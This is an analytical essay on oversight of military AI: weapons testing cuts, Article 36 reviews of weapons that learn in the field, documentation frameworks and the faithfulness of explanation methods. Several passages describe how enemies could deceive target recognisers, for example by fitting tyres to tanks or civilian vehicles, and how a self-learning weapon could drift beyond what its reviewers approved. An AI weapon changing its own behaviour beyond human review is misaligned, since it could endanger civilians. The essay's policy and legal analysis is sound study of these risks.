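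The manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, because the department considered its test procedures for them immature. It would therefore not cover a language model that advises commanders or an American equivalent of Centaur, the software that learned air combat in virtual fights. Wood's alternative to explanation is least developed for some of the systems that are hardest to explain.

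### The office that oversees operational testing

Wood assumes that armed forces act in good faith, test extensively and set their weapons to avoid false targets even if that means missing some real ones. In the United States, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued the manual, is responsible for checking much of this. Congress created the office in 1983 to oversee the operational tests that the armed services' own test agencies carry out, and to report on the results.

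The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a May memorandum by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, limited the office to its legally required functions and 30 civilian posts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office previously had 126 such posts, 106 of them filled. Hegseth argued that the office had redundant functions that slowed weapons delivery, and he expected the change to save $300 million a year.

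GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff told auditors they had to cover more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff cuts do not account for the whole drop, since Breaking Defense also mentions cancelled and merged programmes. In June 2026 the office was still analysing whether its workforce matched its workload.

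An August letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) shows how the cuts may affect new technology. Citing GAO, it says only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in the Pentagon's faster "middle tier" of acquisition are on the oversight list. Staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid some tests. The letter also argues that the department is not complying with the 2026 defence act, which requires it to request enough money for the testing office to do its job. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reports that in July the testing office restricted access to 25 years of its annual reports.

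GAO did not report that any AI weapon had entered service without proper testing, and some of its evidence comes from staff who had an interest in describing the cuts as harmful. The services can still test thoroughly on their own. But an armed force that relies on testing instead of explanation needs more testers with more expertise, and this office has lost most of its civilian posts.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

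A model that has learned to recognise sand instead of tanks may pass 30,000 trials as easily as 300, because developers often split one collection of images at random into training and test sets, and the same misleading cue appears in both.

An explanation might reveal the mistake after a few images, by showing that the ground contributed more to the score than the vehicle did. The Department of Defense guidebook similarly argues that a model can do well on a limited number of test cases by chance, so those who rely on it need evidence that it makes decisions for the right reasons. The guidebook treats such evidence as necessary for extending test results to other conditions.

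Testers can sometimes find a wrong cue without an explanation. In metamorphic testing, they change an input in a way that should not affect the answer and see whether it does. They could replace the sand in a picture with grass, for example, and check that the model still recognises the tank. But someone first has to suspect that the model is relying on the ground. Twenty features with two possible values each produce more than a million combinations (2^20), and real scenes vary in many more ways. An explanation can suggest which features to change, and the test can then show whether the suspicion was right.

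Wood can accept nearly all of this, since he wants engineers and troubleshooters to have explanations. Unlike those who make explanation a condition of using force, he does not think operators need them too. If engineers discover that a model relies on sand, they can retrain it or tell operators not to use it where there is no sand, a rule operators can follow without seeing a heatmap.

His division between the laboratory and the battlefield is harder to maintain when a system keeps changing. Retraining can alter a system's performance unpredictably, so the guidebook suggests that armed forces may want to leave diagnostic instruments in it throughout its service life, despite the extra weight and power use. Troubleshooting then continues during operations. Government testers also need access to the instruments and the training data, which contractors may regard as their own property. The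 guidebook advises officials to negotiate this access in the contract, since testers who cannot examine a model may have to run longer and more expensive tests.

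## The view that learning on the battlefield must be limited or forbidden

Test results, handlers' experience and engineers' explanations all describe a system as it was when someone examined it. A weapon that learns in the field may have changed since then without anyone noticing. Some lawyers and diplomats would therefore limit what such a weapon can learn, or forbid it to learn during operations. Their main argument is that officials approve a weapon in a legal review on the assumption that it will be the same when soldiers use it.

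### What a legal weapons review decides

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions if only some uses would be unlawful, but the weapon must stay out of service if every use would be.

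Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun. In tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately when it drives fast over rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can turn these results into a checklist for commanders, but if the vehicle keeps learning, the checklist may no longer describe how it performs.

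Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse, and they must apply all of the state's international obligations, including human rights law. The Protocol does not prescribe a procedure, so a committee or a single official can conduct the review, usually in secret. More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review their weapons. According to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), the United States, which is not a party, has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974.

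Buchan thinks states must also review some decision-support systems. He regards Lavender as a means of warfare because it helps people identify targets, even though they make the final decision. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a similar American system might be subject to neither legal review nor the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

### Reviewing a weapon that will change

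Reviewers of a conventional weapon can leave many questions to the commander, who chooses the target and judges whether the attack is proportionate. An autonomous weapon selects targets itself, so its reviewers also have to ask whether its selections will comply with the law. If the weapon learns in the field, they have to ask this about selections it has not yet learned to make.

McFarland and Assaad (2023) write that, on a plain reading of Article 36, reviewers would have to anticipate everything a self-learning weapon might encounter, how each encounter would change it, and whether the changed weapon would still act lawfully. They suspect that this is technically infeasible for all but the most tightly constrained systems.

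Many lawyers therefore favour further reviews of self-learning weapons after deployment. But a review should prevent unlawful use, and a weapon that learns to do something unlawful between reviews can keep doing it until the next one.

McFarland and Assaad accept reviews after deployment on one condition. Each review must cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything it might reasonably learn to do before the next review. Let R be the set of all these behaviours, and let L be the set of behaviours that would be lawful in the circumstances for which the state approves the weapon. The condition is then

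R ⊆ L

which means that every behaviour the weapon can reach before the next review must be lawful. Nobody can list R completely for a complex system, so McFarland and Assaad require reviewers to be "sufficiently certain" of this rather than to prove it.

For a frozen model, R contains only the present behaviour and does not grow. Reviewers can make a learning system's R smaller by reviewing the system more often or by restricting what it can learn. More frequent reviews help only if the system changes gradually. If a single update can alter its behaviour abruptly, even daily reviews may come too late, and only restricting the learning will work. If reviewers cannot be confident that R lies within L, they should not approve the learning.

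McFarland and Assaad decide which kinds of learning need a new review by distinguishing between finding better ways to reach a fixed goal and adopting new behaviour. For example, a system that locates and shoots targets may learn to aim ahead of a moving target, because this only makes it better at the same task. But it may not learn to fire closer to civilians than its reviewers assumed, even if this would make it more likely to destroy the target. Learning that increases the risk to civilians, or changes the kind of risk, requires people to review the weapon again.

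The two kinds of learning in this example partly overlap. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second and a shell takes two seconds to reach it. The system learns to aim 30 metres ahead, where there may be a bus stop. A rule that fixes the goal but lets the system choose its means would not protect the people waiting there. The limit has to apply to where the shell will land. For example, engineers could add a check that blocks any shot expected to land within 100 metres of a civilian, and put it in a part of the software that learning cannot change.

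Such a check works only if the system can recognise civilians. If the system is also learning what people and vehicles look like, it may stop recognising some civilians and fire close to them without the check registering a violation. It is therefore much safer to let a weapon learn how to aim than what to aim at. But a clever enemy will often attack the weapon's ability to recognise targets.

McFarland and Assaad also mention practical obstacles. Reviewers may be unable to reach a weapon during combat, and each weapon may learn different things from its own experience. An army that deploys 500 identical weapons could soon have 500 different ones to review. It could avoid this by pooling the weapons' data and sending them all the same tested update, but then it would be retraining the weapons between missions rather than letting them learn in the field.

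A weapon has no legal duties, so the people who deploy it need to know what they are deploying. Soldiers also learn in combat, without a legal review each time they learn something, but they have legal duties of their own and a court can punish them for violations.

### Tyres on tanks

The best military argument for allowing learning is that the enemy adapts. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by two US Army officers, describes a scenario from a May 2025 symposium in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the sensors of autonomous weapons no longer recognise the tanks as military objectives.

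This is drift that the enemy has caused deliberately. A frozen model and every copy of it will keep making the same mistake. The mistake may not harm any civilians, but it puts the troops facing the tanks in more danger. The two officers think an armed force may sometimes need to update its weapons within hours rather than weeks or months.

Wood and Hamilton add that deployed models benefit from retraining on current data from the theatre of war. Testing and evaluating a model can take longer than developing the next version, so a force that always waits for complete test results may be using a model that its enemy has already learned to deceive.

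Suppose people retrain the model on pictures of tanks with tyres on them, then check that it still recognises ordinary tanks and does not mistake lorries for tanks. The model may still have learned that a pile of tyres is a sign of a tank, which would put a lorry delivering tyres to a garage in danger.

Testers who think of this can look for pictures of civilian vehicles carrying tyres. The system would have to classify about 300 independent pictures without a mistake for them to be 95% confident that its error rate for such vehicles was below 1%. It may be hard to find that many before the evening, and testers will not think of every object that resembles a tank with tyres on it. Updating quickly therefore makes testing less thorough, even when people control the update.

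If the weapon learns by itself, it also needs a way to determine which answers are right. It might track a tank while the crew covers it with tyres, and so have the correct label for the covered vehicle. More often it would have to use its own confident guesses as training data, so an early mistake could lead to later ones. The enemy could also exploit the learning by putting tyres on civilian vehicles. Buchan mentions a similar deception, in which a school bus is altered so that the system classifies it as a military transport vehicle.

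The scenario is therefore a good argument for fast retraining, but a weaker one for letting a weapon learn without people. If a few hours are available, someone can label the pictures and decide whether to release the new version. Learning in the field has a clearer advantage when jamming blocks updates to the weapon or when the enemy changes its methods within minutes. In both cases, it is also hard to check what the weapon has learned.

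Wood and Hamilton propose saving time by placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, which could consult them as they wished. Review would then continue alongside development instead of starting at the end, when a defect may force engineers to redo every version built on the faulty one. This could shorten the delay before a retrained model enters service, but it would not help with what a weapon learns after it leaves the company.

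The two Army officers want to bring reviews closer to the front. Legal advisers in military units could carry out preliminary reviews, and headquarters in the theatre of war could approve modifications to a system the Army had already reviewed centrally. A central board could fast-track urgent cases with help from AI. Buchan accepts that commanders may legally conduct reviews with their legal advisers, but doubts that they will always have the technical knowledge or access to experts needed to review a weapon that uses AI. A legal adviser near the front can confirm that an update is supposed to make the weapon recognise tanks with tyres on them, but finding out what else the update has changed requires test equipment and people who know how to use it.

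### How large a change needs a new review

Buchan argues that an existing weapon becomes "new" under Article 36 after a material change. Software that passively defends a state's own networks needs another review if it is modified to pursue attackers into the attackers' own networks, but an AI-enabled drone does not need one if engineers only make it smaller and lighter to save fuel. Buchan therefore rejects the idea that states must review AI weapons continuously while they are in service. Australia plans to continue reviewing autonomous weapons after they enter service, and the UK's published position is that any change in a system's use or capability leads to further review.

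The update for tanks with tyres on them is harder to classify than Buchan's examples. The weapon's function is still to find and destroy tanks, which suggests that nothing material has changed. But the weapon will now attack objects that it previously ignored, and the original reviewers didn't consider those objects when they judged its ability to distinguish tanks from civilian vehicles. The change in what it attacks seems more important than the unchanged function, because a mistake about these objects could kill civilians.

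People also can't judge whether a change is material by how far the parameters have moved, because a small adjustment may greatly affect behaviour and many large ones may barely affect it. Testers may therefore have to do much of a review to find out whether they need one. When a system is retrained, someone at least knows that it has changed, but a weapon that learns in the field would have to detect and report its own changes. McFarland and Assaad mention research on systems that could do this. Reviewers would also need reliable update records and methods of explaining a model that keeps changing.

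US Army rules resemble Buchan's test. If soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion no longer applies and a central office must review the weapon again. The two Army officers still ask the Army to decide when retraining on new enemy tactics counts as such a modification, so the rule evidently does not settle the case of the tyres.

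The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 adds a separate policy review, in which three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. The directive exempts some defensive weapons that operators supervise. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

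Tyres on tanks are a countermeasure, so whether an update to recognise them needs new approval depends largely on what officials originally approved. If they approved the weapon for use against tanks with improvised coverings, after tests with several kinds, the update might not need new approval. If they considered only uncovered tanks, it probably would need it. Officials can therefore prepare for fast updates by deciding in advance which changes are acceptable, much as McFarland and Assaad want reviewers to do for learning. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review for urgent military need.

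Section 3 of the directive, on testing, requires testers to confirm that people can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data. Before approving the weapon for service, officials must also verify that engineers can do this quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive thus treats fast updating as a safeguard as well as a military advantage.

After a weapon's first operational tests, testers must check that any further change has not degraded critical safety features, using automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. They must also identify any new states in which the system can operate, and test these further if the Pentagon's operational testing office so directs. The armed services must monitor each system and its surroundings for changes that require more tests.

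These rules do not explicitly forbid learning in the field, but they suit a weapon that changes in separate steps. Testers probably could not check every change if the weapon modified itself repeatedly during an attack. The rules also rely on a testing office that has lost most of its civilian posts. The department's 2021 tenets for responsible AI also encourage real-time monitoring, but the GAO official who directed the October review told KJZZ that they are in a memo, not a department instruction.

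The directive may soon change. RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* (2026), a Russian-language article based on Washington Post reporting, states that the Pentagon had not published the new version by the end of September, although the president's deadline had passed.

A more recent policy on weapons against drones, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September, puts more emphasis on speed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should complete a weapons review within ten days of receiving the information they need, and that the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* adds that this ban applies only if the system's configuration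 is also the same. It is unclear whether retraining a model would count as changing the configuration. If not, officials could not order a new safety review after retraining unless they already knew that it had created a new risk, even though that review would be the most likely way to find the risk.

### The United Nations draft

States have discussed international rules on lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries. A group of governmental experts drafts possible rules. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains wording the group had provisionally agreed on, though no part would be final until the whole text was.

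Under the draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would limit learning in the field but not ban it. The draft does not define mission parameters, but a neighbouring clause mentions limits on the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks. If these are the mission parameters, a weapon could learn to aim better but could not extend its search into the next town on its own.

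The clause is less clear about a weapon that learns to recognise tanks with tyres on them. The weapon's permitted target type is still "tank", but the objects it treats as tanks have changed. Another clause may cover this case, because it calls for states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies targets. However, that clause does not specify whether the review must happen before the weapon acts on what it has learned.

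A stricter provision prohibits using autonomous weapons whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires. Using a weapon that learns without restriction could easily violate this rule. The draft also calls for states to use realistic testing, guidance and training to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. It recommends understandable interfaces but does not use the word "explainable". In this respect it is closer to Wood's position than to the view that armed forces may use only systems whose behaviour people can explain.

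States revised the text in 2026. Before the group's final session, the ICRC (2026) urged them to keep the existing elements and add a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people directly. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that in early September 128 countries agreed on a text that was not yet public.

According to RTVI, American and Russian diplomats obtained several cuts over about 15 hours on the last day. The cuts removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that states take ethical considerations into account, and that a person check AI-selected targets before an attack. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian article based on the same Washington Post report, quotes a Human Rights Watch warning that weaker rules could mean more civilian casualties and less accountability.

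The words "predictable" and "reliable" do not appear in the December draft, so negotiators must have added them during 2026 and then removed them. The December draft does have a similar requirement, that people can anticipate a weapon's effects. Neither article covers whether that requirement or the clause on real-time learning stayed in the text, so this is unconfirmed.

Some governments also interpret the remaining text narrowly. According to a UN transcript of the September session, Turkey said that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and do not require constant human control over a weapon. It also opposed using the group's work as a basis for a binding treaty.

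The convention's review conference considered the issue in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. According to A News, states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although the UN secretary-general had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible.

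The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, which 163 states had called for in a General Assembly committee in October. It again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. A ban on unpredictable weapons would probably cover a weapon that was free to learn new ways to recognise targets during an attack, but it might still allow one that could only improve its aim within limits people had tested. States would have to decide how much unpredictability to tolerate, and the expert group may take until late 2028 to propose an answer.

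## The view that a documented history can stand in for an explanation

Whatever limits states place on learning, someone must be able to show what a weapon has learned and who approved it for service. On the fourth view, such a record, if good enough, can replace an explanation. Even if nobody knows why a model misidentified a relief lorry as a missile launcher, the armed force can still show which data developers trained it on, how testers examined it, what changed since the previous version and who approved the release. The Israeli colonel who was sometimes satisfied with traceability held a version of this view.

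Armed forces already rely on records in this way. A pilot cannot tell whether a particular turbine blade will hold, but the maintenance file shows which batch it came from and who inspected it. If it cracks, engineers can find every other engine with a blade from that batch. Records also tie each decision to a person who can answer for it, such as the officer who accepted a known weakness. An organisation can keep such records for any model, however opaque.

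However, the same kind of record supports fewer conclusions about a learned model than about a casting, because engineers know how casting flaws lead to cracks but have no such theory for learned models.

### What the documents contain

A dataset sheet, also called a datasheet or data card, describes the training data. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018 as a list of questions about why the data were collected, what they contain, how they were labelled and what they are suitable for. To keep the sheet readable, the template in Google's *The Data Cards Playbook* limits the opening summary to 200 words. The sheet is for developers who may reuse the data and testers who want to know what is missing. If a sheet had recorded that every tank stood on sand and every lorry on a road, testers could have suspected the fault in the tank classifier before anyone looked inside it.

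A model card describes the trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2019. They wanted the card to give the intended uses, the uses to avoid, and test results broken down by condition instead of averaged together. Its main readers are people deciding whether to adopt the model. A system card covers the whole product, including its sensors, its other models and its interface.

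An assurance case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that a vehicle recogniser is safe enough for use against armour in open country. Narrower claims support it, each with its own evidence, for example that the test images resemble that country and that the error rate on civilian vehicles is below a set figure. An official who has to accept the risk can then see which claims lack support. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* proposes this approach for the Pentagon, with evidence ranging from the origin of the training data to cybersecurity tests, and proposes that teams maintain the case while the system is in use.

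Assurance cases are hard to check. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports discussions with stakeholders in a German project, identifies the lack of objective criteria as a problem, since different auditors should ideally reach the same verdict. Auditors also need expertise in both safety and data science. Suppliers may want to hide part of the argument to protect trade secrets, even though auditors may need that part to judge the case.

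Operator instructions are the shortest of these documents and the only ones most soldiers will read. They should turn the other documents' findings into rules about where to use the system, when to distrust it and how to switch it off.

### The Pentagon's toolkit

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) combines most of these documents in its *Responsible AI Toolkit*. The toolkit centres on an assessment called SHIELD, an acronym for six activities.

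A team building a vehicle recogniser would begin by setting foundations, which involves identifying the relevant law and policy and writing "statements of concern". These can be as short as a sentence or two. One concern might be that the model could mistake civilian lorries for tanks. CDAO wants an estimate of impact and likelihood with each statement. In the second activity, "hone operationalizations", the team decides how to measure the concern and examines its data. The questions in CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* include whether the data undersample some classes, whether they have become stale and how the team records any cleaning. The team enters the answers in the data card.

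The team then tries to improve the model and evaluates the result. At the test stage, CDAO recommends checking whether the model is robust to drift, poisoned data and deliberate attack, and whether users can understand its outputs. CDAO describes "log for traceability" as updating the cards and risk assessments and, at deployment, setting up incident reports and a procedure for finding the root cause of failures. The last activity is continuous monitoring. The team should settle any questions labelled "gate" before moving to the next stage.

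A companion guide, CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)*, describes how to score risks. Teams sort risks into social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability factors. They rate each risk's probability and consequence in four bands, read a score from a matrix, choose a mitigation and score the risk again. In the guide's example, a mitigation makes an extreme event very unlikely instead of likely, which lowers the score from 12 to 4. The team adds up the scores within each factor. If one system has a social score of 7 and a second system depends on it with a strength of 30%, the first adds 2.1 to the second system's score.

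The numbers are less exact than they look. "Very unlikely" covers every probability up to about 20%, so a fatal misidentification in one of every six attacks scores the same as one in a million attacks. An extreme event in that band scores 4, which is under the guide's example limit of 6 per risk. The example also mentions zero risk of harm to people, which no weapon could meet. CDAO does warn that the guide is not a go/no-go test and that decision makers must set their own limits.

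CDAO recommends that teams retrain the model often enough after release to keep it relevant, and that they be able to roll back a system that does not work as intended. Teams should plan to update their assessments if the system gains new functions, drift occurs, or they use training sets outside the scope of the original data. The team must judge whether pictures of tanks with tyres on them are outside that scope.

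The toolkit has no legal or policy authority of its own, so projects don't have to use it, but they can use its documents to show that they have plans for meeting Directive 3000.09. Support for the toolkit among senior leaders has weakened. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that the AI strategy of January 2026 does not discuss ethical use. Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the department renamed the office responsible for the toolkit on 18 November. It is unconfirmed whether the renamed office still maintains the toolkit.

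### British and European schemes

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, is binding on the ministry's own staff and comes close to adopting the documentary view outright. It separates what teams "must" do from what they "should" do, and designing models to be interpretable is only a "should". Where nobody can explain an individual decision, the ministry relies on testing to establish the overall risk.

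Several of the record-keeping rules are mandatory. Teams must record the provenance of data from collection until the data enter the model, and keep all data that influence the output under version control. Every model for real-world use must come with the information people need to judge its risks, such as its assumptions and known weaknesses. Each major part of the ministry must send an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

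When developers update a model, testers must check both old and new behaviour to catch "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an old ability while learning a new one. Before anyone reuses a retrained model, the risk owner must have enough information about the model to understand the risk. JSP 936 does not forbid learning in the field, but plans for a system that will do so should explain how people will control and assure the changes.

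The ministry acknowledges a gap in the documented history. In conventional software, engineers can trace each requirement to the lines of code that carry it out, and trace those lines back to the requirement. With machine learning, they often can't do this at the most detailed level because no one wrote the part of the system that carries out the requirement, so the record is weakest where the model is opaque.

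JSP 936 was still the main British framework in mid-2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. The Ministry of Defence promised to review it at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026, but whether one took place is unconfirmed. The ministry also called JSP 936 an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying it. Outsiders cannot easily judge the detailed guidance in Part 2 because it is unavailable to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page made with the ministry's research laboratory.

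The European Defence Agency, through which EU governments cooperate on military equipment, published *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* in May 2025. EU defence ministries had approved the white paper in December 2024. One annex, *Trustworthiness Properties*, pairs definitions of properties with ways to measure them, such as injecting errors and simulating attacks. Another, *AI Use Cases for Defence*, describes keeping models up to date in a contested environment as a challenge and says that operators need an interpretable view of the system's status. The white paper is advisory, so it does not require anyone to document or retest an updated model. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk civilian systems but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

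### Civilian rules for systems that learn

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, allows a manufacturer to have certain future changes approved along with the device by submitting a "predetermined change control plan". Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, and assesses the benefits and risks. An update that follows the plan needs no new application, though one that goes beyond it generally does.

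Setting the pass mark before anyone has seen the results is stricter than keeping a good record. A military version could allow retraining on new kinds of camouflage, provided that errors on civilian vehicles stay below a fixed number. This is easier in hospitals, where patients do not try to deceive the scanner, but it would suit a military facing an enemy whose deceptions are roughly foreseeable.

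The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concentrates on how developers produce the model. Its 2024 guidance for machine learning applications calls for "learning assurance", in which developers set requirements for the data, show that the data meet them, verify the training, and verify that the model performs the same way on the aircraft's hardware. The guidance covers models that developers freeze before approval and excludes those that learn in operation.

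The aviation regulator EASA asks for explainability as well as a documented history, while the FDA's change plans largely leave explanation aside. Under EASA's approach, developers and investigators need one kind of explanation, and a pilot or controller needs another kind, delivered in time to be useful. Neither agency's scheme binds armed forces. Both schemes depend on an outside body that can refuse approval, and the Pentagon's toolkit has no such body.

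### The record for an updated vehicle recogniser

Suppose that an army retrains its vehicle recogniser after the enemy starts putting tyres on tanks. Version 8 replaces version 7. With invented figures, its record could look like this:

| Entry | Content | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Version 8, derived from version 7; digital fingerprint of the parameter file; compatible cameras | Maintainers, investigators |
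| Reason for the update | Version 7 missed 800 of 1,000 tanks with tyres | Commanders, legal reviewers |
| New training data | 4,000 pictures from two districts, with dates, cameras and labellers; none taken at night | Developers, testers |
| Training | Code version, settings, starting parameters, person in charge | Developers |
| Tests on old cases | Ordinary tanks missed: 30 of 3,000, as before. Ordinary lorries taken for tanks: 24 of 3,000, up from 3 | Testers, legal reviewers |
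| Tests on new cases | Tanks with tyres missed: 90 of 1,000. Civilian vehicles carrying tyres taken for tanks: 6 of 300 | Testers, legal reviewers |
| Limits on use | Not at night; not near garages or scrapyards | Operators |
| Approval | Official who accepted the risk, date, date of next review | Commanders, investigators |
| Way back | How to restore version 7, and the error rate that triggers this | Operators, maintainers |

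A hurried team would be most tempted to shorten the entry for old cases. On the 7,000 pictures used to test both versions, overall accuracy rose from 88.1% to 97.9%. A card with only those two figures would show a great improvement, although the model now mistakes eight times as many ordinary lorries for tanks. A reviewer who sees the full entry might send version 8 back or restrict it to areas without civilian traffic. Under a change plan that allowed, say, only 6 in 3,000 lorries to be mistaken for tanks, the army could not release it at all.

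The identity entry is most useful after something has gone wrong. If version 8 hits a lorry, the fingerprint shows which other units have the same model, so those units can stop using it that day. Investigators also need separate records made during the operation.

### How complete the records are in practice

The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024), covers civilian practice. It analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently. The sections on limitations and evaluation, which a legal reviewer or commander would need, were among those they most often left out. The study indicates which sections people skip when nobody requires them, but it is a poor guide to what developers would document under a defence contract, because most of the cards came from volunteers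 with no regulator to satisfy.

Insisting on documentation may not be enough. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a formal safety case, a precursor of the AI assurance case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people preparing it had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because of its long service record, and they treated the work as paperwork. Engineers could in principle have understood every part of the Nimrod, which contained no learned model. A team documenting a neural network has a harder job and the same temptation to treat it as paperwork.

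Evidence about military AI is less direct. GAO surveyed ten Pentagon projects but did not assess their data cards. KJZZ reports that six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system operationally, and that most projects had taken at least initial steps towards the department's responsible AI tenets. According to Military Times, the council meant to help such projects did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and during that gap four parts of the department had difficulties that collaboration might have eased. Such a council could settle differences in how the guidance is interpreted, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The Pentagon has agreed to give the council a charter and address a staff shortage.

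Armed forces also buy much of their AI, and a buyer cannot document data it has not seen. CETaS (2024), a British research centre on security technology, lists opaque supply chains and a lack of robust security testing among the risks of involving industry. JSP 936 also requires suppliers' data to have documented origins. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes October's United States procurement guidance on large language models, which allows officials to demand model or system documentation. The documentation is meant for checking factual accuracy and ideological neutrality, however, and officials may adapt the requirements to each purchase.

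### Judging a single decision

Even a complete record contains only general facts about a model. Some officials blur the distinction between such facts and an explanation. Virginia's state government has a model card form titled *AI Explainability Template*, whose fields include intended use, training data sources and accuracy. This information is useful, but someone could fill in every field without learning why the model produced a particular output.

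General facts can still bear on a particular case. Imagine that version 8 labels a vehicle covered in tyres as a tank, in a district with 50 civilian vehicles carrying tyres for every tank disguised with them. From the test results, the model will correctly flag 0.91 of each such tank on average, and will wrongly flag 2% of the 50 civilian vehicles, which is 1. The chance that the flagged vehicle really is a tank is

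0.91 / (0.91 + 1) ≈ 48%

An operator who knew this would not fire on the label alone. The best argument for the documentary view is that no one had to look inside the model to work this out. But the calculation gives the same 48% for every vehicle of this kind, so it cannot distinguish the tank from the lorry on its way to a garage. For that, the operator needs another look at the vehicle, or some indication of whether the model was responding to a gun barrel or just to the tyres. The figure also depends on the local ratio of lorries to tanks, which no model card contains.

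IEEE 7001, a standard that the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021, draws a fairly precise boundary between documentation and explanation. It sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Those who build, buy or regulate a system choose the level. For users, level 1 requires documentation of how the system works and what to expect of it, and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, a user must be able to ask the system why it has just done something and get an immediate answer. Level 4 extends this to what the system would do in a given situation, and level 5 requires continuous explanation adapted to the user.

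Cards, assurance cases and instructions can take an operator as far as level 2. They can take a certifier or legal reviewer, who judges the system before release, much further. An army that wants the person deciding whether to fire to reach level 3 needs a method that gives reasons for individual outputs, and those reasons are useful only if they accurately describe how the model produced each output.

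## Whether explanation methods show what a model computes

A system's explanation of an output is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model actually computed. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, if a system highlights the gun barrel to explain why it identified a tank in an image, the explanation looks convincing even if the model ignored the barrel. Faithfulness is hard to check because engineers use explanation methods when they do not know what the model computed, so they usually have no correct answer to compare the explanation with.

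Radar recognition of vehicles offers a partial solution to this problem, because researchers have known about one of its faults for two decades and can measure that fault without any explanation method.

### A fault to look for

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image of the ground from radar echoes. Researchers usually test vehicle recognition in such images on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, which American defence agencies released in the late 1990s. Modern networks classify about 99% of its test images correctly. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained and tested a network on the same images with the vehicle blanked out, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the vehicle type correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

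The ground around each type of vehicle evidently differs enough to identify the type, like the sand under the tanks in the earlier example. A newer benchmark has the same fault, although its images show 40 civilian vehicle types in several scenes. Accuracy was 63.3% with the vehicles removed from the images, against 2.5% for guessing.

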